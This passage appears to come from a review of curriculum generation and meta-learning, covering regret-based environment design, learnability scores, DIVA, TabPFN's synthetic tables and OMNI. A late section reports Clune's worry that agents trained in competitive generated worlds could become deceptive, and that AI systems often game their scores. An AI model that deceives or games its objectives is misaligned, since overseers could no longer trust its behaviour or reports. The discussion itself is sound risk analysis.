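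In the mazes, the robust version did significantly better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. In a car-racing game tested on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, it beat ordinary replay with half as many training updates. PAIRED did badly there because its generator exploited differences between the two agents. It made tracks that happened to suit the second agent, the tracks became simpler over time, and the learner drove poorly even on easy ones. Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but it still did worse than training on random tracks.

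So random generation with a good filter beat a trained generator. Jiang and colleagues expected this to hold only while random search can still find useful levels. They also note that their guarantee, like PAIRED's, assumes an equilibrium that training may never reach.

### Editing the levels that worked

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combines replay with POET's idea of mutation, because replay alone can't build on a good level. If a maze teaches the learner something, a slightly harder version of it probably would too, but a random generator is unlikely to produce one. ACCEL trains the learner on a replayed level, edits the level (for example by adding or removing a few blocks), and has the learner play the edited version without training. It adds the new level to the collection only if the level's estimated regret is high enough. This assumes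 that small edits change regret only slightly.

ACCEL began with empty rooms and soon produced mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods. Its agents solved 53% of test mazes measuring 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than those in training. Robust replay solved 25%, and all other methods failed. The successful agents roughly kept to the left-hand wall.

The second test used POET's walker. Here regret takes over the job of POET's score thresholds, and a single walker trains on all the courses. Ten runs of each method gave the following success rates, with ALP-GMM as an earlier curriculum method:

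| Test course | Robust replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (not in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely challenging courses | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The last row uses POET's definition of "extremely challenging", with new obstacles for every attempt. ACCEL's collection contained more and more of these courses as training went on, without using POET's transfers between walkers or its novelty bonus.

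ACCEL also used much less computation. In the main walker experiment, it took 2.07 billion simulator steps. The paper gives this as under 0.5% of POET's total in the results section and under 0.05% in the introduction. The higher figure fits better because POET's 20 walkers, with 512 attempts each per iteration, up to 2,000 steps per attempt and 25,200 iterations, would take at most about 516 billion steps.

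The ACCEL researchers did not run POET, so they compared the two methods using POET's published courses. On six extremely challenging courses based on these, ACCEL's walkers rarely succeeded, though nine of ten runs solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. Unlike POET's walkers, they met a new arrangement of obstacles at every attempt. ACCEL produces one walker that copes moderately well with many courses, whereas POET's walkers may cross courses that no single walker can. ACCEL's result is closer to the goal of meta-learning because one learner has to handle the whole distribution of courses, but it shows zero-shot generalisation, not faster learning.

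Editing improved results in both domains. Starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker than for the mazes. This reliance on simple starting levels limits the method, because some problems have no obvious simplest level.

### High regret where there is nothing to learn

Regret measures how much better the best possible agent would do than the learner, which can be more than the learner is able to improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of either arm and no clue as to which. Success scores 1 and failure −1, so a learner that guesses averages 0, while an agent given the goal's location would score 1. The regret is 1, and practice cannot reduce it. An ordinary maze with a top score of 0.9 has a regret of at most 0.9, so the generator keeps returning to the T-mazes.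 The learner is then minimax regret optimal but may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze.

They tested this with exact regret to rule out poor estimates as the cause. Robust replay trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on actual mazes. In another game, the learner had to pull the right one of 64 levers, and the generator could show or hide the answer. The score counted ten times as much when the answer was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer gives an average regret of about 19.7 points, while ignoring a visible one gives at most 2. The learner trained almost only on hidden answers and did no better than chance even when the answer was visible.

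Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, plays the regret game in rounds. After a round settles, it keeps the learner's behaviour in the situations that the round's levels produce, removes all levels that the learner can't tell apart from them, and plays again with the rest. They prove that worst-case regret over all levels stays as low as before, and that the largest regret on the remaining levels never rises. With ReMiDi, the learner pulled the right lever every time the answer was visible. On four simulated robots with similar unlearnable levels mixed in, it scored between 193 and 344, compared with −50 to 126 for robust replay.

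The researchers designed these levels to cause the problem, and they say it has rarely been serious in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, so the generator doesn't stay on the levels with the highest true regret. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is hard to compute in a complex environment.

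### Do the estimates measure regret?

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested the estimates on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using distance readings. The study collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%, and compared each estimate with the success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and had no relation to how much the robot could still learn. Positive value loss was weakly related to learning potential but varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered also got high scores. The robot therefore spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its future reward badly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

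They proposed selecting levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on the level. Tzannetos and colleagues had derived this score in 2023 for simpler settings. It multiplies the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, p, by the room for improvement, 1 − p. On a solvable level with only success or failure, regret is roughly 1 − p, and the two compare as follows:

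| Success rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Regret on a solvable level | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The Sampling For Learnability algorithm typically tries the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then makes 50 training updates, with half of the levels from this collection and half drawn at random, before building a new collection.

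To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random but solvable levels, found the share on which each learner did worst, and ran the learner on those levels again, so that one unlucky run wouldn't count. Learners trained for learnability did better on their worst levels than those trained with domain randomisation, replay or ACCEL. The averages over all levels were similar in the robot simulator with a single robot, so the gain was in the difficult cases. The method also beat replay and domain randomisation on a set of meta-reinforcement-learning tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, where replay had the same amount of computing time. (A later section covers the larger XLand project.)

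The researchers also tested exact regret by scoring solvable levels with 1 − p, and this did about as well as learnability. That supports the theory behind regret and suggests that the problem is in the estimates. The same formula performed poorly when they left in unsolvable levels, because it gives those levels the highest score.

Learnability works only when each attempt either succeeds or fails and the environment is deterministic, and measuring p takes many extra attempts. It doesn't solve the T-maze problem either, because a learner that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability forever. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey on training language models, adds that the score doesn't measure novelty or diversity. A thousand nearly identical mazes, each solved half the time, would all get the highest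 score.

Learnability is still described as a prevailing alternative to regret in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels. Other work tries to improve the regret estimate. *TRACED* (2025), for example, adds information about how the environment changes from one step to the next and how training on one task affects learning on others.

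### Larger levels in 2026

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the learner can walk around the door. Only a few layouts force it to fetch the key first, and these are the hardest to learn. The usual regret estimates miss them. Positive value loss gives high scores to levels where the learner does better than it expected, but on a hard level the learner tends to do worse. Maximum Monte Carlo works only if the learner has made at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on a hard level.

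Their estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage, is based on the learner's missed chances. Suppose the learner predicts a score of 0.3 at the start, the prediction rises to 0.7 when it picks up the key, and then it wanders off and fails. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is deterministic, the best policy could have scored at least 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The full method averages such gaps over the whole attempt and over different time spans. Because predictions can be too optimistic, an impossible level might also get a high regret estimate, so Mead and colleagues set the estimate to zero for any level that the learner has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are just out of reach, so the learner has to solve a hard level by luck at least once before it can start practising it.

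They also returned to training a generator. PAIRED's generator places dozens of objects and then gets a single reward, so it is hard to tell which objects made the difference. In their method, the generator builds each part of the maze only when the learner is about to see it, and gets a reward for that part. It builds nothing in places the learner doesn't visit. This method matched or beat replay in small mazes, and its lead grew in larger ones, where random search seldom finds a useful level. That confirms what Jiang and colleagues expected in 2021, at least for grid mazes with keys and doors.

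Other work from 2026 addresses the difficulty of adapting tasks to a learner that keeps changing. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the curriculum determines the learner's experience and the learner's behaviour determines the next curriculum, so neither has a fixed target. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, consider settings where the generator can observe the learner only a limited number of times. Their generator uses a compact description of the learner's policy, based on its behaviour in a set of evaluation environments, and trains partly on synthetic records of interactions with the learner.

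### Rewarding progress itself

Regret and learnability are both proxies for how much the learner would improve by training on a task. The idea of measuring that improvement directly predates PowerPlay. Schmidhuber recalls that agents in his group's earlier work got a reward for improving their model of the world, which motivated them to invent tasks with the greatest expected learning progress. He adds that standard reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to work with such a reward, because the reward changes as the agent learns.

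In 2019, Clune proposed a reward for generators that combines learning progress with an advantage over an agent that starts from scratch. Suppose an experienced agent learns to open locked doors in 100 episodes and a new agent needs 500. The generator is rewarded for this environment because the experienced agent still had something to learn and its earlier training helped. A room with an unpredictable lever offers neither learning progress nor an advantage over the new agent. Clune hoped that the comparison with a new agent would exclude problems that are hard in arbitrary, uninteresting ways, but he said the idea still needed development and experiments. Applied literally, it takes a lot of compute, because every candidate environment requires training two agents. It is also the only one of these rewards that directly measures what meta-learning aims for.

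*All Life is Problem Creation*, from 2025, trains a generator, the proposer, to create environments and rewards it for the learner's improvement on a chosen target task. The proposer sees how the learner behaves in a few diagnostic environments, so it can address the learner's current weaknesses. In mazes, it learned to propose levels that differed from the target mazes. The learner then improved faster than one trained directly on the target mazes, both on those mazes and on unfamiliar ones. Generative teaching networks also optimize for a target task, but this generator can adapt to each learner.

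The same question arises for language models that set their own problems. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), on coding agents, compares rewards that depend only on the success rate p, including 1 − p and a function that peaks at p = 0.5. These rewards all assume that difficulty indicates learning value. But many coding tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as requiring specialist knowledge that the training tasks don't cover, and practising them doesn't help with other tasks.

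One solution is to train a copy of the model on each batch of new problems and test it on reference problems, but this takes an extra training run per batch. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead compares two gradients at the model's current weights, one for the new problem and one for the reference problems:

reward = (g_new · g_ref) / (‖g_new‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the new problem's gradient and the gradient of the reference problems. It is 1 if training on the new problem would push the weights in the same direction as training on the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if a model has two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0), a problem with the gradient (3, 1) scores 0.95, while one with the gradient (0, 5) scores 0, although it would change the weights more. *Socratic-SWE* uses the same cosine,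 multiplied by a check that the task is valid.

The comparison takes little compute because it replaces a training run with a single gradient, but it predicts only the effect of a small step. It also requires a target again, in this case the reference problems. *CompassPlay* notes that it matters whether these problems appear in the generator's instructions, presumably because a generator that sees them could earn its reward by copying them.

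## Why is it difficult to make tasks that are both varied and like real problems?

The scores in the previous section select tasks from which a learner can still gain something. They don't measure whether those tasks resemble real problems, so a learner could keep improving on tasks unlike any real problem. This matters because meta-learning fits the learner to its training tasks, and the learner then treats every new task as if it were one of them.

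### The task distribution as a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* gives the probability of each possibility before any evidence comes in. The task distribution has this role in meta-learning. Suppose the generator draws task θ with probability p(θ), and the learner sees only its own history *h* of actions and results. The outer loop looks for the policy π with the highest average return, Σ_θ p(θ) U_θ(π). After any history, the best policy acts as if the current task had the probability

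p(θ | *h*) ∝ p(θ) · p(*h* | θ)

where p(*h* | θ) is the probability of those results in task θ. A task that never occurs in training has p(θ) = 0, and no evidence can raise a product that starts at zero.

Theorists had argued that a fully optimised meta-learner must be Bayes-optimal in this sense. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four kinds of *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They chose tasks whose optimal behaviour they could calculate. After training on episodes of 20 steps, recurrent networks made almost the same predictions as the optimal agents and earned almost the same rewards. The networks also worked similarly inside. An optimal agent only has to keep a few tallies, such as each arm's wins and losses, and the researchers could translate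 these tallies into the network's internal state and back with little change in the output.

To see what this means for a learner facing an unfamiliar task, suppose it trained on two-armed bandits in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and either arm is equally likely to be the good one. A reward from arm A is nine times as likely if A is the good arm, and a miss from A is nine times as likely if B is. The learner needs to track only one count, *n*, adding 1 after a reward from A or a miss from B and subtracting 1 after a miss from A or a reward from B. The odds that A is the good arm are then 9ⁿ to 1. Pulling either arm gives equally strong evidence, so the learner has no reason to explore. The best policy is to pull A when *n* is positive, B when it is negative, and either one when it is 0. On the training bandits, this policy soon averages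 close to 0.9 rewards per pull.

Now the learner meets a bandit in which A pays with probability 0.1 and B with 0.3:

| Count | Arm pulled | Chance that the count rises | Chance that it falls | Average pulls until the next tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25 |
| 0 | A or B at random | ½(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.4 | ½(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6 | |
| Below 0 | B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1/(0.7 − 0.3) = 2.5 |

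From one tie to the next, the learner pulls A once on average (0.5 + 0.4 × 1.25) and B twice (0.5 + 0.6 × 2.5). It therefore pulls B, the better arm, only two thirds of the time and earns (0.1 + 2 × 0.3)/3, or about 0.233, per pull. Always pulling B would earn 0.3, and choosing at random would earn 0.2.

More experience doesn't help, because the learner's training left it with only two explanations, and both are wrong. Each miss from one arm counts as strong evidence for the other, so the count keeps returning to 0. A learner that recorded each arm's payouts separately would eventually find that B pays three times as often as A.

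A trained network might not follow this calculation exactly. Long runs of misses from both arms are very rare in the training bandits, so the outer loop hardly corrects what the network does after them. Mikulik and colleagues tested their networks on the same kinds of bandit used in training, although some episodes ran to 30 steps. The theory describes what training rewards, so a network's behaviour on other kinds of task could be better or worse than the example suggests.

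Training on bandits with every pair of payout probabilities would solve this problem, but the same reasoning applies to the number of arms, to payouts that change over time, and to problems that aren't bandits. Each extension makes the prior cover more possible problems, so the learner can assume less about a new one.

### Encodings that can express anything

A narrow encoding runs out of new tasks, as POET's first one did. Enhanced POET's terrain networks can produce any landscape, but they can't add other kinds of objects, such as a door. Clune lists swimming, chess and mathematics among the challenges that the original obstacle courses could not include, along with anything involving sound or smell. He calls an encoding *Darwin Complete* if it can create any possible learning environment, by analogy with "Turing complete", which describes a system that can run any computation.

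Clune suggested a generative teaching network built as a recurrent neural network, because recurrent networks are Turing complete. In theory, it could produce things as different as labelled images, opponents in a game, and a three-dimensional world with sound and touch.

As with program code, however, useful environments make up a tiny part of such a space, and Clune warns that searching it might be intractable. He describes a similar problem in the search for robot controllers, where almost endless different settings of the network weights make a robot fall over immediately. He therefore recommends looking for variety in what the robot does rather than in its weights. For environments, the equivalent is variety in what a learner has to learn.

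### Random families of tasks

*Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (Miconi, 2023) describes an encoding of intermediate size that generates whole families of small tasks, where each family requires learning to learn. The encoding specifies a few states, what the agent observes in each, where each action leads, and a list of rules for rewards. Some entries are variables that take new random values for every task in the family. For example, a two-armed bandit has one state, two actions that lead back to it, and a variable payout probability for each action.

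Two additions make the encoding more powerful. A variable can stand for a *special state*, such as the place where a reward is hidden in a given task. A *flag* records whether something has happened, such as whether the agent has picked up a key. With these, Miconi could describe several standard tests of learning, including the Harlow task, in which an animal or agent must learn which of two new objects brings a reward.

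He then filled in the entries at random. One of the resulting families happened to be a simple version of a key-and-door problem. The agent earned a reward for entering one state only if it had already visited another state, which changed from task to task. Miconi chose examples that he found interesting, so they don't show how often such a family comes up, and he did not train any learners on them.

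Larger structures rarely arise by chance. Miconi notes that random generation is unlikely to produce the regularities of a maze. In a five-by-five maze with four possible moves, the table showing where each move leads has 100 entries, and each entry is one of 25 cells. Filling the table at random gives 25¹⁰⁰ equally likely results, about 10¹⁴⁰. Fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them describes a maze, even counting every arrangement of walls and every numbering of the cells. Miconi therefore adds the grid by hand, arranging the states in rows and columns and connecting the neighbours.

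A random family of tasks can also be useless because the same policy is best for every task in it. Suppose each task has two arms. Arm A gives a reward with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and arm B with probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The tasks differ, but the best policy is always to pull A. Miconi calls such families *iso-optimal*. Once the outer loop has found the shared policy, the agent has nothing left to learn within a task.

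One proposed filter samples several tasks from a family, calculates the best policy for each, and tries each policy on the rest. It rejects the family if every policy is also optimal on all the other tasks. This works because the tasks are small enough to solve exactly, which isn't true of a simulated world. The filter also checks only that a family requires learning, so a family can pass without resembling any problem outside the generator.

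### Many settings, few problems

*Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) studies encodings in which very different settings produce nearly the same task. In its first domain, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and looks for a hidden goal. The goal's row depends on the sum of 24 settings, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. There are about 282 billion combinations, with sums from −24 to 24. But more than 95% of random combinations have sums between −8 and 8, so the goal is nearly always close to the middle rows.

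The second domain was *Alchemy*, a game in which the agent must discover how potions change stones. Each stone starts in one corner of an invisible cube, described by three coordinates that are each 0 or 1. Costales and Nikolaidis gave each coordinate eight binary settings and made it 1 only if all eight were 1, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening at random. About 99% of random stones therefore start in the same corner.

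Their method, DIVA, is a quality diversity algorithm, like those that POET builds on. Each of its niches is a kind of level, described by measurable features such as the position of the goal or the amount of curvature in a racetrack. DIVA also needs a small sample of feature values from the tasks that the agent will face, 100 by default. It works in three stages:

1. Generate random levels and measure their features. Mutate the levels, keep those that fill new niches, and gradually move the search towards the range of feature values in the sample.
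2. Restrict the niches to that range and continue until most of them hold a level.
3. Train the learner on levels from the collection, drawing each niche about as often as the sample suggests it will occur.

The learner takes no part in the first two stages. ACCEL and robust replay estimate regret by having an agent play a level, which takes much more computation than measuring the level's features.

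DIVA trained better learners than random settings, robust replay or ACCEL in all three domains, the third of which was a racing game. This was meta-learning, because each learner got several attempts at a task and kept its memory between them. In the grid, Costales and Nikolaidis gave the two regret-based methods, robust replay and ACCEL, three times as many environment steps in total as DIVA, but the two methods still didn't find the missing goals. In *Alchemy*, both methods produced roughly as many different settings as DIVA, but the stones in those settings were too alike to prepare a learner for the full game.

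In racing, DIVA's learners even did better on the Formula One tracks from the robust replay experiments than learners trained directly on the intended distribution of tracks. Costales and Nikolaidis suspect this is because DIVA happened to produce fewer but sharper bends, which the real tracks also have. If so, the benefit came from an accidental bias in the generator.

The comparison with ACCEL was uneven, however, because DIVA had information that ACCEL lacked. People had chosen the features, with some hand-tuning in *Alchemy* and racing, and the sample showed which values mattered. Costales and Nikolaidis also made the encodings awkward on purpose, because most released simulators have carefully designed settings. Their experiments show that a search can find variety in a badly organised space when someone knows what kind of variety to look for. That may often be a reasonable condition.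 They point out that, for a household robot, it is easier to find the dimensions of typical houses than the simulator settings that would reproduce them.

Selecting for learning potential helped when the features were slightly wrong. Costales and Nikolaidis combined DIVA with robust replay on a racing collection whose niches didn't quite match the target, and performance returned to the level of the well-matched collection. Adding replay to the well-matched collection made no significant difference.

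### How many tasks does it take to learn to learn?

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues write in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) that it is hard to generate tasks that are both diverse and structured like the real world, so they altered real datasets instead. To make a task from a set of handwritten digits, they multiplied every image by the same random matrix, which made each new pixel a mixture of all the old ones. They then shuffled the labels, so that every 7 might be labelled 3. Images of the same digit still resemble one another, but the learner has to find out from examples which labels go with which images.

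Their learner was a Transformer that read a sequence of labelled examples and predicted the label of the next one. Its weights stayed fixed during a test, so any improvement along the sequence had to come from the examples. Its behaviour depended on the number of training tasks:

- With few tasks, it memorised them. It did well on those tasks from the first example and did not improve along the sequence.
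- With more, it learned to identify which training task it was facing. Its predictions improved along the sequence, but only on tasks from training.
- With at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks, and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from a different dataset.

An ordinary classifier that saw only one example at a time never reached the last stage. Larger versions could store more tasks, in proportion to their size, but did not generalise to new ones.

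Kirsch and colleagues then compared the Transformer, trained only on altered digits, with other learners. The table shows each learner's accuracy on the 100th example after 99 labelled ones. Guessing would give 10%. VSML is an earlier meta-learned algorithm whose designers built in more structure.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | MAML | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 74% | 70% | 54% | 79% |
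| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62% | 51% | 48% | 68% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 55% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19% | 15% | 17% | 24% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 10% | 11% | 17% |

The result on clothing images matched that of a Transformer trained on altered clothing images. So crude variations of a single dataset can produce a learning procedure that works on other datasets. This is some of the clearest evidence that the number of tasks matters even when nobody designs them to be realistic.

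The last two rows show the limit. Photographs are hard to learn from 99 examples, and randomly mixing the pixels had removed the most helpful regularity, that neighbouring pixels are related. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%. The learner was still general, but the knowledge about photographs came from the pretrained network.

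More tasks also made training harder. With many tasks, the Transformer could remain on a plateau for around 35,000 steps before it began to learn from examples. Within 50,000 steps, it reached the general stage only with large batches and enough, but not too many, tasks. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label order for part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. General learning still followed, even when they biased the batches heavily toward that order.

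### Synthetic tables and real predictions

The strongest case for generated tasks comes from tables, such as a spreadsheet of patients with a column to predict. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a Transformer called TabPFN on about 130 million artificial tables. Like Kirsch and colleagues' learner, it learns from a new table by reading the labelled rows, then predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

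A hand-designed program writes the tables. It uses *structural causal models*, in which each quantity depends on its direct causes plus some noise:

1. Draw the general properties of the table, such as the number of rows and columns.
2. Draw a random graph whose arrows point from causes to effects.
3. Give each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
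4. Send random numbers through the graph. Each pass produces one row.
5. Choose some points in the graph as the visible columns and another as the target. Then distort some columns, sort others into ranges, or delete a share of the cells.

Suppose a small graph has three points in a chain. The second is the sine of the first plus noise, and the third is "yes" if the second is above 0.5. If the first becomes the visible column and the third the target, the network has to infer a wave-shaped rule from the labelled rows. If the program also includes a column from an unconnected part of the graph, the network has to learn that it is irrelevant. Because some tables have missing cells, the network also learns to deal with those without a hand-written procedure.

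The program defines a prior p(θ), where θ is a causal model together with its settings. Training minimises the average of −log q(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *D* is the set of labelled rows and q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer *y* for a new row *x*. The network with the lowest average loss approximates the Bayesian prediction under this prior.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets from real applications, with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, while the strongest alternative, a decision-tree algorithm called CatBoost, averaged 0.752. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per dataset and still did better than alternatives that had been tuned for four hours. It also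 worked on tables much larger than any it had trained on, which had at most 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns.

This result shows that a learner trained only on generated tasks can beat conventional methods on real ones, but the generator itself was tuned using real data. Hollmann and colleagues designed their program to imitate known features of real tables. They then chose its settings by random search, keeping those that did best on a separate collection of real development datasets.

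Later versions cover more kinds of table. The first TabPFN, from 2022, handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. It ranks first on the main public benchmark and on several more difficult ones. The report also summarises a 2026 study by Purucker and colleagues, who found that earlier models of this type did well on clean tables but fell behind tuned conventional models on some kinds of practical data. These included tables whose test rows come from a later period or a different group, such as a hospital not in the training rows.

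This is what we would expect if the prior left out such cases. Prior Labs changed the program to generate more realistic grouped tables, wide tables and columns with very many categories, and the new model improved on all three. The architecture changed at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to the prior alone. Tuned neural networks trained separately on each table still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, although the new model matches the best alternatives on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows.

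*Shaping the Prior* (May 2026) isolated the effect of the prior by comparing nine versions of a table generator while keeping the architecture and training budget fixed. Using more kinds of causal mechanism accounted for most of the gap between the weakest baseline and the best versions, even without imitating the flaws in real data. Combining the greatest variety with the greatest realism worked less well. The paper's explanation is that 40,000 training tables were too few for the network to learn both. Variety and realism can therefore compete for the same training budget, even when a generator can produce both.

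Table generators also need a minimal criterion, which has the same purpose as POET's lower score limit. *TabAbax* (2026) discards any graph whose target can't be learned from the visible columns and draws another. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) checks that the columns and the target have a common cause in the graph, and tests the finished table for a predictive signal.

Tabular data is an easier case because researchers can describe a large share of tables with one compact family of models, generating a new table takes little computation, and the learner doesn't need to explore. Nobody has a comparable family for all the tasks an agent might face in a simulated world.

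### Clune's grounding question

Clune asked how to ground the generator, meaning how to make its environments relevant to "us and our universe". He made several suggestions but did not claim to have solved the problem.

One way to make generated tasks more like real problems is to place every environment inside a simulator of real-world physics. This shrinks the search space and makes the learned skills more likely to be useful and understandable to people. But it gives up Darwin completeness, the ability to represent any possible learning environment, since a physics simulator is poorly suited to teaching subjects such as algebra. The tasks also inherit any errors in the simulation.

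Another option is to give the generator access to the internet. It could then set tasks such as classifying real photographs, imitating skills from online videos, solving textbook problems or improving on existing machine-learning benchmarks. Human activity would provide the structure, and the generator would only have to turn it into tasks. Clune expected that internet access would also make the resulting AI better at communicating with people.

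His proposed reward for generators favours environments that earlier experience helps an agent to learn, which encourages the environments to share structure such as common physical laws. But the reward only compares generated environments with one another, so a set in which objects fall upwards would score as well as one in which they fall down. Something else has to ensure that the shared structure matches the real world.

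Clune also gives a reason to worry less about this. He calls his approach a bet on learning in simulated worlds. He argues that if the process produced a truly general intelligence, it would learn quickly in our world too, for example after a transfer to a robot, and people could learn to communicate with it. But the bandit learner learned very efficiently on its training tasks and then failed to learn a slightly different one, however long it tried. Clune's argument works only if the generated worlds are varied enough that the agent can still learn in a world unlike any of them. Grounding became necessary because that variety is difficult to produce.

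### Agents whose training tasks nobody chose

Clune considers his approach more dangerous than building AI piece by piece. He describes it as an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. He thought a sudden jump was unlikely soon and that there would probably be signs beforehand, but that someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and realise only afterwards what they had done.

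His other main concern is the agents' values. Researchers have less control over these when an algorithm invents the training environments, and the conditions that work best might also be the most harmful. For example, agents in a fiercely competitive world might become violent or deceptive because these traits help them survive. A researcher could cause this unintentionally by not noticing what the incentives favour. Clune supports this point by noting that AI systems commonly find unexpected ways to maximise a score. The *Zelda* agent that kept swinging its sword is a harmless example. If competitive worlds were also the fastest route to general AI, or if people merely believed so, some organisations would have a reason to use them despite the risk.

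He adds that such a system would probably be a large black box, but concedes that this might not matter because hand-built neural networks are already so hard to understand. These arguments rest on an analogy with evolution, and the paper contains no experiments on them.

Clune says he published the idea anyway because he believes that technology does more good than harm on balance, though he allows that this case could be an exception. He also thinks that society would pursue the approach regardless if it were the fastest, and that it is better for people to know the risks in advance. He reports that intelligent people he discussed the decision with disagreed with it. He calls for safety research specific to this approach and wants the algorithms' developers to do some of it.

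Clune also raises the issue of the agents' own welfare. Evolution produced human intelligence through a process that caused an enormous amount of animal suffering, and he sees no good reason to rule out that sufficiently complex artificial agents will have feelings. He therefore asks whether it would be ethical to run an open-ended process in which agents suffer, even if the suffering helped to produce general AI, and whether society should ban research on such algorithms.

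## What changes when pretrained models invent the tasks?

Clune suggested using the internet to make generated tasks more like real problems. Large language models made a version of this easy to try, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human text. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to judge which tasks are worth practising and, increasingly, to write the tasks.

### Asking a model what is interesting

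Regret and learnability can be used to find tasks of the right difficulty, but they don't distinguish worthwhile tasks from slight variations on old ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns. Every pattern is learnable, so a curriculum based on learnability alone keeps offering more of them.

Formulas for novelty don't reliably identify interesting tasks, because an agent can score well on them with solutions that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People can usually recognise an interesting task but can't define what makes it interesting. They also write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, so OMNI asks a language model trained on that writing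 which tasks are interesting.

OMNI bases the probability of drawing a task on *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on that task. It measures this as the difference between a fast and a slow running average of the success rate. A fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. A language model is then given a description of the environment and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the probability of drawing a boring task by 0.001.

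Suppose the agent's learning progress is 0.06 on "collect three pieces of wood" and 0.02 on "make a stone pickaxe". Sampling in proportion to learning progress alone would select the wood task 75% of the time. If the model labels that task as boring because the agent can already collect two pieces, it is selected only 0.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that they treated as impossible. A single agent trained on all of them for 100 million steps, with the current task in its observations. The table gives the median of ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

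| How the curriculum chose tasks | Tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and language model | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Only 15 tasks counted as interesting, so at least 67 of the 82 were boring tasks that the agent had practised very little. Practising the varied tasks apparently also taught it most of the repetitive ones.

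The language model did almost as well as a perfect filter based on the researchers' own labels. It also coped when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. These are fairly simple judgements, though, and a short hand-written rule could have removed most of the wood-collecting tasks. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise redundant tasks without such a rule, but not that it can recognise a valuable task nobody has thought of.

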